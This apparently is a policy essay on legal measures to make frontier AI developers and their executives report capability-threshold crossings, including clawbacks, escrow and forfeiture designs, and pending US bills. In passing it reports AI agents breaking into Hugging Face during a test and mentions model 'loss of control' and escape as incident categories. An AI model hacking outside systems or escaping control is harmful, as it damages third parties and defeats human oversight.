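One of the two US clawback rules for listed companies is Section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. If misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the chief executive and finance chief must repay the bonuses and share awards they received in the year after the faulty accounts came out, plus any profits from selling the company's shares during that year. They must repay even if the misconduct was not theirs. Maynard Jenkins, former chief executive of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto, returned $2.8 million in 2011 although the SEC did not accuse him of taking part in the company's fraud. Only the SEC can enforce Section 304, and it has seldom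 done so.

The SEC's newer rule, which stock exchanges put into effect in 2023, applies even without misconduct. A company that corrects a material error in its accounts must recover any bonus from the previous three years that its executives would not have earned on the correct figures. The company must do so itself or risk losing its listing.

Neither rule would apply to an executive who hid a threshold crossing, because the crossing would not usually make the accounts wrong. A legislature could adapt the 2023 rule to apply when a company is found to have failed to give notice. Executives would then lose the bonus linked to the launch whether or not they were at fault. Taking back a bonus that an executive should not have received is much easier to justify without proof of fault than a fine or a prison sentence.

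### Bonds and the coal mines

A bond secures the money before anything goes wrong. Under a 1977 federal law, a company that wants to open a surface coal mine must first post a bond large enough for the state to restore the land if the company does not. The state releases the bond in stages as the company finishes the work. If the company abandons the mine, the state keeps the money and does the work itself.

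Usually an insurer guarantees the bond, or the company deposits cash or other assets. But the law also lets states accept a self-bond, which is only a promise from a company that looks financially strong. Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, three of the largest American coal producers, went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. Together they had promised roughly $2 billion of restoration through self-bonds. Wyoming held $411 million of self-bonds from Alpha and settled during the bankruptcy for a priority claim of $61 million.

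Some bonds are too small. When the owner of the Summitville gold mine in Colorado went bankrupt in 1992, it left a bond of less than $10 million for a clean-up that cost more than $150 million. States may also be unwilling to seize a bond. In 2020 West Virginia asked a court to appoint a receiver for a failing company with more than a hundred mining permits, because it feared that taking over the sites would overwhelm its clean-up fund.

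An AI developer that pledged its own shares as security would repeat the self-bond mistake, since the shares might be worth little after a disaster. Cash held by a third party is safer. The amount of security would be harder to set than for a mine, where an engineer can estimate the cost of moving earth and treating water. Nobody can make a comparable estimate of the harm from a late warning about a dangerous model, which creates a legal problem as well as a practical one.

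### Why courts refuse some agreed penalties

A court may refuse to enforce a penalty in an ordinary contract, because contract law generally compensates the innocent party rather than punishing the one who broke the contract.

The leading English decision is the UK Supreme Court's *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi; ParkingEye Limited v Beavis* (2015). Makdessi had sold a controlling stake in an advertising group and promised not to compete with it. He broke that promise, so under the contract he lost the last two instalments of the price and could be made to sell his remaining shares cheaply. ParkingEye charged Beavis £85 for overstaying a car park's two-hour limit by almost an hour. The court rejected both men's arguments that these were unlawful penalties.

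The court replaced the old test of whether the sum was a genuine estimate of the loss. A clause is now unenforceable if it imposes a detriment "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" of the innocent party in having the contract performed. The buyer of Makdessi's company had a legitimate interest in his loyalty that went beyond any loss it could prove, and the car park's owners had one in keeping spaces free for shoppers. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard suggests that a legitimate interest could probably include a social one. If so, a safety body that contracted with a developer could argue that its interest in early warning of a dangerous model justified a large sum, even if the developer's silence had caused it no loss.

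American courts are stricter. They usually require an agreed sum to be reasonable given the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it. The loss from a late warning is hard to price, which would help a developer's counterparty. But if a developer hid a crossing and nobody was hurt, a court might well find that $100 million was an unenforceable penalty. The same objection can apply to bonds, although courts are more willing to let the state keep the full amount when a statute requires the bond.

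Drafting can avoid some of this. The UK Supreme Court held that the clauses in Makdessi's contract were not penalties for breach, because they set the price he would receive if he stayed loyal. Delaware's Supreme Court reached a similar result in 2024, when it allowed companies to enforce agreements that make employees forfeit their shares if they join a competitor. A developer could likewise grant shares that vest only if the officer has given every required notice on time. California protects wages already earned, but its courts have let companies cancel unvested shares.

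A settlement with the government is safer than a private contract, especially if a judge makes it a court order. If California and OpenAI settled their lawsuit, the settlement could include a timetable for disclosures and a set penalty for each missed deadline.

### A worked design for a frontier developer

The terms below are an illustration. No government or company has proposed them.

1. Before training a model, the developer files its tests and cut-offs with an outside verifier. The notice period starts when the computer logs a score at or above a cut-off, or when the developer's staff conclude in writing that they cannot rule out a crossing.
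2. The developer has 72 hours to send a confidential notice to the verifier and a government office. The notice need only give the result and explain what is still uncertain.
3. The developer puts $400 million in cash into escrow, an account that an independent bank controls. It loses all of this if it conceals a crossing.
4. The chief executive and the officer responsible for notification each hold $20 million of shares that vest over four years. An officer forfeits all of them if she knew of the result, or should have known, and did not make sure that the notice went out.
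5. A developer that gives notice late, but before the verifier has started asking questions, loses only 15% of the escrow. The officers responsible lose 15% of their shares.
6. The developer or an officer can appeal within ten days to a panel that neither the developer nor the verifier appoints. The panel has 60 days to decide, and the money and shares stay frozen until it does.

The verifier would need access to the test logs and the right to repeat tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose paying outside supervisors from a pooled fund, so that no laboratory pays the people who scrutinise it. They also want a record of every decision by a supervisor not to act. The verifier should not keep forfeited money, or it would profit from finding breaches. The penalties that the inspector general imposes, for example, go into the trust fund that pays for Medicare's hospital care.

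OpenAI would probably have met the 72-hour deadline with GPT-6 Astra, because it told the public a day after concluding that it could not rule out Critical ability. But if an earlier test result had passed a cut-off, the 72 hours would have started then, and OpenAI might have had to send the score while its experts were still discussing it. That seems acceptable for a confidential notice.

An officer might gain $2 million by staying silent, perhaps from a bonus tied to the launch. If she has a 0.3 chance of being caught, her expected loss is 0.3 × $20 million, or $6 million, which is more than she would gain. The same is true of a company that would gain $50 million, the figure used earlier for California's law, because its expected loss is 0.3 × $400 million, or $120 million.

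The fifth term covers an officer who has already missed the deadline. If she lost all her shares for being a day late, she would have no financial reason to come forward on the second day. The charge for late notice must be more than her $2 million gain, or she could wait until after the launch, report then and still profit. It must also be well below the $6 million she can expect to lose by staying silent, or she would do better to say nothing. The charge is 15% of her shares, or $3 million.

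### Changing the numbers until the design fails

The design stops working after fairly small changes. In the table, each row changes the original example only in the way described.

| What changes | Expected loss from silence | Gain from silence | Does the design deter her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $6 million | $2 million | Yes |
| The chance of being caught falls to 0.1 | $2 million | $2 million | Barely, if at all |
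| The chance of being caught falls to 0.05 | $1 million | $2 million | No |
| She gains $10 million from the launch | $6 million | $10 million | No |
| All but $5 million of her shares have already vested | $1.5 million | $2 million | No |
| The company secretly makes up 70% of her loss | $1.8 million | $2 million | No |
| The panel overturns half of all forfeitures | $3 million | $2 million | Yes |
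| The panel overturns half, and the company makes up half of what she loses | $1.5 million | $2 million | No |

Nobody knows the chance of being caught, which makes it the least reliable of these figures. The verifier can raise it by repeating tests at random. Increasing the forfeiture instead is a poor substitute. At a 0.05 chance of being caught, the officer would need more than $40 million at risk for staying silent to become unprofitable, and a panel might hesitate to take that much from someone over a disputed score.

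The fourth row matters most for founders. An executive with $1 billion of shares in her company gains $10 million if silence keeps their value just 1% higher, so a $20 million forfeit would not deter her. The forfeit would have to be a fixed percentage of her shares. At 5%, she would have $50 million at risk and an expected loss of $15 million. An executive with no shares to lose would have to put up cash or future pay instead. Sam Altman, for example, told a Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI.

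The arithmetic also depends on the officer caring only about money. If she believes that her company must build the most powerful model before a less careful rival does, she may accept a large personal loss to keep a crossing secret. Or she may take the danger seriously enough to give notice of a crossing without the threat of a penalty.

### Who really pays

A company can defeat the purpose of a personal penalty by paying it. Delaware law lets a company cover an officer's legal costs, settlements and fines if she acted in good faith and reasonably believed she was serving the company's interests. The company can also buy her insurance for liabilities it could not lawfully cover itself. Most policies exclude deliberate fraud, but often only after a court has made a final ruling that fraud occurred, so an officer who settles before then may keep her cover. In 2021 Delaware's Supreme Court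 held that public policy did not forbid insurance against fraud.

Some rules prevent companies from covering penalties meant for individuals. The SEC's 2023 rule forbids companies from reimbursing executives for clawed-back pay or buying them insurance against the loss. A federal appeals court held in 2010 that companies cannot indemnify officers for repayments under Section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. In Britain, a financial firm may not pay a fine that the FCA has imposed on one of its staff.

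An AI agreement should copy these bans, but a board could still get round them. It could give the officer a larger bonus the following year and call it a reward for something else. A new employer could also replace the shares she lost, as banks commonly do when they recruit from a rival. In 2017 British regulators introduced rules that let a banker's former employer ask for such awards to be cancelled. The agreement could require the board to report every change in a named officer's pay to the verifier for three years after a forfeiture. That would make a secret payment riskier, but it would not reveal one from an investor or a friendly company.

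### Disputes and withdrawal

A developer with $400 million at stake will argue about whether it crossed the threshold. Tying the notice to a logged score is meant to avoid a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, since the panel would only have to decide what the model scored and when the notice arrived. Written doubts are a less reliable trigger, because staff might learn not to write them down.

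GSK had to prove its own compliance, and it makes sense to require a developer to prove that it gave notice on time, since it has the records. But the verifier should have to prove that an officer knew or should have known of the result, because the officer may lose a large part of her wealth.

Withdrawal is harder to prevent. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that a contract is least binding when it is most needed, because a laboratory facing a costly decision can leave the agreement, reorganise itself or move the work to a country that the contract does not reach. They suggest that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers could refuse to deal with a laboratory that leaves. The agreement could also keep the escrow locked for two years after a developer gives notice, and continue to cover any model already in training. A developer could then not avoid its obligations by leaving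 right after a bad score. It could still leave before training its next model, and Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that unwilling companies will have to be bound by statute.

### When rivals agree terms together

A developer may refuse to sign unless its rivals do. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that binding limits on training and release take effect only once a set number of laboratories have signed, as a treaty takes effect after enough countries have ratified it. The same condition could apply to the penalties here, so that each company could sign without fear of being the only one bound.

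The number of developers that must sign before an agreement takes effect has to be chosen carefully. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 must be ratified by all 44 countries on a list, and it has still not taken effect because several of them refuse. The Paris climate agreement needed any 55 parties that together produced at least 55% of the world's emissions, and it took effect within a year. An AI agreement that required every leading developer to sign would give each of them a veto, and a company could sign for the publicity while expecting another to refuse. An agreement that required, say, four developers with most of the industry's computing power would be harder to block.

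But agreements between rivals can break competition law, and a good motive is not a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

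A joint promise to delay dangerous models would be the most exposed to an antitrust challenge, because it limits what the companies sell. A joint promise to warn the government is much easier to defend. The forfeitable pay could cause unexpected trouble. American authorities treat agreements between employers to fix pay as potentially criminal, and rivals that agreed on how much of an executive's pay to put at risk might come too close to fixing pay. A clause that binds each company only if the others sign also makes it hard for them to deny that they acted together.

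The companies could reduce the risk by having a government agency write the terms and by sending their notices only to the verifier, so that no developer learns a rival's results. They could also ask the Justice Department to state in advance whether it would object, but its answer would not bind private claimants or the states. An exemption passed by Congress would be safer, but if Congress were willing to legislate, it could require the notices and the escrow directly, without an agreement among the companies.

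A single developer can avoid most of these difficulties by signing first with a government and leaving its rivals out of the contract. It would have to accept being the only company bound, but giving confidential notice is a far smaller burden than promising to stop training. The condition requiring enough signatures could then apply only to the more burdensome promises.

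## Bills that would reach AI companies and their executives

An agreement binds only the developers that sign it, so binding the others requires a statute. By early December 2026, members of Congress had introduced or outlined at least six measures on frontier AI, and none had become law. Two of them would allow prison sentences, one for defying an emergency order and the other for hacking by an AI agent. Neither would make it a crime in itself to hide that a model has crossed a capability threshold. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, came closer.

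### SB 1047 and the perjury clause

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Early versions would have required the developer of a very large model to send a new state agency an annual certificate of compliance, signed under penalty of perjury by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. The certificate would also have had to describe the serious harms the model might enable and the results of the developer's capability tests.

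In California, perjury means wilfully stating as true something material that one knows to be false, and it carries up to four years in prison. An officer who knowingly and falsely certified that a model had failed a hacking test could therefore have gone to prison, even if the model had never hurt anyone. An officer who certified nothing would have missed the deadline.

Y Combinator, a leading start-up investor, warned that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate how others would misuse their software. Wiener answered that perjury requires a deliberate lie, so an honest mistake would not count. He was right about the law, but the certificate contributed to the confusion because it covered both test results, which an officer can check, and compliance with a duty that depended on predicting what a model might do. An officer could reasonably worry about how a jury would view the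 statement about compliance after a disaster.

In August 2024 Wiener accepted amendments that replaced the perjury clause with civil penalties and dropped the new agency. An officer would still have had to sign a statement to the Attorney General, but the bill no longer contained any criminal penalty. Its largest fines, 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model and 30% for later violations, applied only if the violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. A company that hid that its model had crossed a threshold, but did not release the model, would probably not have faced these fines.

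The concession gained Wiener little. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but OpenAI still opposed it, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, regardless of how people used them, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous.

### What the FRONTIER Act would make developers report

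Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill has five original cosponsors, including Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. A frontier developer has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer has also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. For a very large frontier developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

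A large developer must publish a framework with its own risk thresholds and follow it, much as SB 53 already requires. No clause obliges it to announce that a model has crossed one of them, but a crossing could come to light in several ways:

- Every frontier developer must publish its assessments of catastrophic risk, with their results, by the time it releases a model.
- A large developer must send the Commerce Department a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.
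- A very large developer must hire a government-licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months. If new capabilities undermine an earlier favourable finding, the verifier has seven days to tell the department.
- Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours.

The bill defines an incident more broadly than California does. *Congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, an online commentary, points out that three of the four kinds of incident require no harm. One of these is "loss of control" of a model, which counts in California only if someone is hurt. The bill does not define "loss of control", but the Hugging Face break-in would arguably qualify.

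The 72 hours start when a developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. In a case like OpenAI's, a regulator could therefore argue that what staff saw on 27 June 2026 met this standard, however they interpreted it, and that the report was due by 30 June.

The company can be fined up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. In the earlier example, with a $50 million gain and a 0.3 chance of being caught, the penalty had to exceed about $167 million to deter. If the court imposed the maximum, fines for a single continuing violation would reach that figure after 167 days. A developer that hid a result for 90 days would risk $90 million, or an expected $27 million, and would still expect to profit. Daily fines are a far better deterrent than SB 53's flat $1 million, but they work best against long concealment,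 and a developer may need to hide a result only until a launch is over.

### Is hiding a crossing a crime under the FRONTIER Act?

The only crime the bill creates is wilfully breaching an emergency order, or wilfully directing someone else to breach one. The Commerce Secretary could issue these orders to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewals. Breaching an order could cost $10 million a day. Anyone convicted of the crime could be fined $1 million and imprisoned for up to ten years.

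The reporting rules penalise a "frontier developer", which the bill defines as an entity, so only the company pays. The criminal clause applies to a "person", which would include a chief executive who told engineers to keep a suspended model running. The bill does not make any officer of a developer responsible simply for holding that position. The annual auditor must assess whether the company has given named senior staff real responsibility for the framework, but only the auditor and the verifier have to sign a report.

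An executive who hid a crossing might still commit a crime under existing law. The law against false statements to the federal government, which also applies to Zuckerberg's certificates, covers concealing a material fact by a trick or scheme and carries up to five years in prison. Developers do not currently have to report regularly to federal agencies on their models, so there may be nothing to falsify. The FRONTIER Act would require a quarterly summary, and an executive who had a Critical result removed from it could then face prosecution, although the bill itself sets only a civil penalty for the omission. The public report at release would be a weaker basis for a charge, because the developer normally posts it on a website instead of sending it to the government.

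Under the bill's penalties, an executive determined to keep a dangerous model running would be safer concealing a crossing than openly defying an order to suspend the model. The Secretary can suspend a model only if the department knows it is dangerous. A chief executive who reports a crossing may receive an order, and could go to prison if she defies it. If she hides the crossing, the order may never come, and the bill itself would fine her company but not penalize her. Congress could correct this by making it a crime to knowingly conceal a fact that the bill requires a developer to report.

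### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced their bill on 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk, it would apply parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, to companies that knowingly run AI agents and to the agents' developers. A company would be liable if its agent recklessly caused damage by hacking. A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

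Present law generally covers people who intend to break in. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that this intent is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing. But a company can't escape civil responsibility just by blaming its software, because the law treats software as a tool of whoever uses it.

Murphy wants the heads of big AI companies to "develop responsibly or face prison time". MeriTalk's account mentions operators and developers but doesn't describe a duty for any particular executive. Prosecutors might have to show that an executive personally decided to go without a safeguard, or wilfully caused the company's offence, as Joe Sullivan did at Uber.

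Failing to disclose a result does not trigger the bill. Suppose two developers each have a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. One hides the result but isolates the model so that it never reaches the internet. The other announces the result at once, but its safeguards are poor and an agent breaks into a hospital's computer systems. Only the second would seem to face much risk under the bill. The bill would not apply at all to a developer that hid a dangerous biology result.

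The bill could still affect disclosure indirectly. Its "had reason to know" standard makes avoiding testing less useful, since a prosecutor could point to the abilities of earlier models. But a public announcement like OpenAI's about GPT-6 Astra would also give a prosecutor easy evidence that the company knew, so a cautious lawyer might advise a vaguer one. The bill would therefore work better alongside a duty to report.

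Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the senators had introduced the bill. It had not passed either chamber by early December.

### Anthropic's draft and the bills after the midterms

Anthropic has shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes an early, private text that would require the largest developers to test for serious risks, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape.

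Under Anthropic's draft, the government could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model poses a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary act first and go to court later. Crossing a threshold would not by itself count as an imminent risk under Anthropic's draft, because a highly capable model can also have strong safeguards. Baker Botts mentions no criminal penalty and no duty on a named executive.

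The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, has larger fines than the FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) lists fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order. The bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. It might well not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which began in a test and mostly involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill was still in committee in late November. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January, after which bills that haven't passed have to start again.

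Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and outlines of two AI bills were released on the 19th. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs (2026) announced the SAFE AI Act in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*. The bill would include mandatory frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers, but its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, were still writing the text. Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act the same day. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she might proceed without Obernolte, and that her version would require more incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

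Senator Bernie Sanders has gone much further by proposing a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The AP found no consensus on what a final law should contain.

Any of these bills would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI rules. An override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Lau and her colleagues put the Democrats at 259 seats or more in the House and 56 in the Senate, so even a united party would need many Republican votes.

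### California's recommendations of November 2026

California may move faster. On 18 November Newsom released recommendations from a panel of four experts. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state would set minimum safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and release. This would address the main weakness of SB 53, which holds developers to promises they write themselves. An outside tester might also detect that a model had crossed a threshold months before the public found out.

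CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists several other changes that would make it harder for developers to hide that they had crossed a threshold. Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days. Whistleblower protection would cover contractors and former employees, which matters because outsiders often run the most revealing tests. The panel also asked the state to consider assigning auditors to developers. Rif Saurous of METR had told state senators that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories.

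State officials could order an emergency shutdown if a company would not contain a dangerous system. None of the recommendations on CalMatters' list would make an executive personally liable or specifically require a company to report crossing a capability threshold.

Saxena reported in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom's staff had drafted legislation and that he wanted lawmakers to pass it before he left office. Lawmakers were due back on 7 December. If they did not act in time, the task would fall to Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who promised to move quickly in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

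### An offence of failing to prevent harm

Slabe proposes a different crime, a company's failure to prevent harm by its AI, with reasonable care as a defence. British law already has offences of this kind. Under the Bribery Act 2010, a company is guilty if someone acting on its behalf pays a bribe to win it business, unless it can prove it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. A similar offence for fraud took effect in September 2025, and prosecutors do not have to prove that any director knew of the fraud.

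For AI, this would avoid the hardest question in a criminal trial, which is what a company "intended" when its agent did something nobody had asked for. A prosecutor would show that the model caused the harm, and the two sides would then argue about the company's precautions. A developer would struggle to show reasonable care if it had hidden from its own safety staff, or from a regulator, that a model had crossed a capability threshold.

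But such an offence applies only after harm has occurred. The British offences also apply only to the company, so an executive would have to be charged with a different offence. Australia's plan to combine such an offence with mandatory reporting makes sense, because a reporting duty applies before anyone is hurt.

### Strict liability for harm

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, would rely on civil claims instead. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that courts should treat training and releasing advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. The developer would then be strictly liable, meaning it would pay for harm caused by that danger even if it had been careful. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, also favours strict liability for systems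 that are at once highly capable, general and autonomous.

A New Jersey bill would make chatbot providers liable for injuries to users "even if" they took all reasonable care, according to National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*. The bill received a favourable first vote in October and was then before a second committee. It would not cover the victims of a terrorist who used a chatbot, because the victims are not the chatbot's users. In Congress, Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

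Strict liability is better than negligence at encouraging developers to look for dangers, because they pay for harm whether or not they knew about them. Under a negligence rule, a careless developer may prefer not to know about a danger, because the knowledge would be used against it. Strict liability also gives developers a reason to buy insurance, and an insurer would probably ask for test results.

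No company can pay for a true catastrophe, which weakens liability as a deterrent. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage if its developer releases it now, so the expected harm is $100 million. If delay would cost $50 million, a developer that had to bear the full harm would wait. But if the developer and its insurers could pay only $20 billion, its expected liability would be $20 million, and it would release the model.

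Weil proposes awarding punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse. In the example, $80 million of expected harm goes unpaid. If the same danger also carries a 1 in 20 chance of a minor accident, a court could restore the incentive by adding $1.6 billion to the damages for that accident ($80 million divided by 0.05). Judges would find it hard to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen, but the principle is sound.

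As with negligence, neither version gives anyone a claim until a concealed capability causes harm, so the test results do not come out at trial before then. If an accident happens, the claimant has to connect it to the model, which is harder when the developer has concealed what the model could do. Even a known victim may decide not to sue, as Hugging Face did. Liability for harm therefore gives developers good reason to make their models safe but little reason to disclose dangerous capabilities.

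### The proposals compared

"Unspecified" marks a point that published accounts of a measure leave open.

| Measure | Trigger | State of mind | Who is exposed | Most severe penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, early text | False annual certificate | Knowledge that it was false | The officer who signed | Four years in prison | Amended, then vetoed in 2024 |
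| FRONTIER Act, reporting rules | Missing, late or false report | None for a missing or late report; knowledge for a false statement in the release report | The company | $1 million per violation per day | Introduced; Trahan is revising it |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | Breach of an order | Wilfulness for the crime | The company, and anyone who breaches the order or directs a breach | Ten years in prison; $10 million per violation per day | As above |
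| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hacking by an agent, or missing safeguards against it | Recklessness for operators; knowledge or reason to know for developers | Operators and developers, including executives according to Murphy | Prison, for an unspecified term | Introduced |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Breach of its rules or of a shutdown order | Unspecified | Companies that operate covered systems | $20 million a day | In committee |
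| Anthropic's draft | Breach of testing and reporting rules | Unspecified | The largest developers | Unspecified | Private draft |
| SAFE AI Act | Breach of safety and reporting rules | Unspecified | Frontier developers | Civil penalties, amount unspecified | Outline only |
| California's recommendations | Breach of state standards, late incident report or refusal to shut down | Unspecified | Developers | Unspecified | Legislation drafted, not passed |
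| Slabe's offence | Preventable harm | None, but reasonable care is a defence | The company | Criminal conviction | Proposal |
| Weil's strict liability | Harm | None | The company | Compensation and punitive damages | Proposal |

### The case for criminal exposure

Daily fines can be small compared with a developer's income. The annualised revenue Anthropic reported in May 2026 comes to about $129 million a day. A fine of $1 million a day would be less than 1% of that, and the FRONTIER Act's $10 million a day would be about 8%. A company under pressure from rivals might treat the smaller fine as a cost of staying ahead. An executive can't treat prison that way, because she would have to serve the sentence herself.

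The Hawley-Murphy bill would require prosecutors to show a lack of reasonable safeguards, which is harder to prove than concealment. Concealment is also a fairer basis for prison than Slabe's offence would be if it applied to individuals, because concealing something is a choice.

### The case against it

A criminal case may come too late to matter. The Gree executives were sentenced almost 13 years after they learned of the fires, and an AI model is obsolete long before then. A regulator that can demand the test logs and stop a release within days would protect the public better than a conviction a decade later, although a legislature could provide both.

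The threat of criminal charges may also slow the investigation of an accident, because staff who might face charges tend to hire lawyers and stop answering investigators' questions about what a model did. This risk is greatest under a broad offence, where engineers might be charged for poor judgement, and smaller if only those who signed or withheld a report can be charged.

Another objection is that politics could influence who is prosecuted, because federal prosecutors answer to the president. President Trump deals with these companies personally. Lau and her colleagues report that he lobbied Nvidia's board in November to reinstate its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had resigned in a scandal. A president who intervenes on behalf of one executive might also spare a friend from prosecution or press for charges against a critic. A narrow offence with a clear deadline would limit that discretion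 but not remove it. Letting states prosecute as well would provide another check, unless federal law forbids it.

### Federal preemption of state law

Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers for disclosure of catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets of this preemption clause. The clause expressly covers the results and thresholds of risk tests, so a state probably could not make it a crime for a developer to hide a threshold crossing from the state's regulator.

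States could still enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers. California's suit against OpenAI for unfair business practices would probably survive, and so would ordinary fraud prosecutions. But those laws apply far more readily to misleading statements than to a failure to disclose.

The ban on state rules would take effect as soon as the bill became law, but developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. For some months, neither level of government might be able to hold a developer to its framework. The ban also has no expiry date, whereas the June draft that preceded the bill would have displaced state laws for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

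Supporters of a single national rule reasonably argue that a developer that discovers it has crossed a threshold should not have to compare fifty state definitions before a reporting deadline, and that executives should know in advance what conduct would be criminal. Congress could address this by letting one federal notice satisfy every state's reporting rule, while leaving states free to set heavier penalties for withholding it. Trahan's revised outline and the SAFE AI Act both move in this direction by treating federal rules as a minimum.

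### Whether developers would move abroad

Jason Kwon of OpenAI warned in August 2024 that SB 1047 might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that leaving would achieve nothing, because the bill applied to any company doing business in the state. The same answer works fairly well for a federal law such as the FRONTIER Act, because it covers entities in "interstate or foreign commerce" and few developers could do without American customers.

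Moving abroad is also expensive. A developer would need data centres, electricity and a large supply of advanced chips, whose export the American government controls. It would also have to persuade its researchers to move. Australia's plans and Britain's Online Safety Act suggest that other countries are not necessarily more lenient.

Even if a company stays in the United States, the person who decides whether to report could escape personal liability by working abroad, beyond the courts' reach, like the Chinese executives in the Gree case. A law could require that the responsible officer live in the United States and have the authority to send the notice without anyone else's approval.

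The hardest case is a model that an American company's foreign affiliate trains and uses but never sells to Americans. A rule tied to release would not cover it. Congress could cover it with a rule that is tied to training and makes the American parent responsible for its affiliates, but inspectors would have no right to enter the affiliate's facilities without the other country's help.
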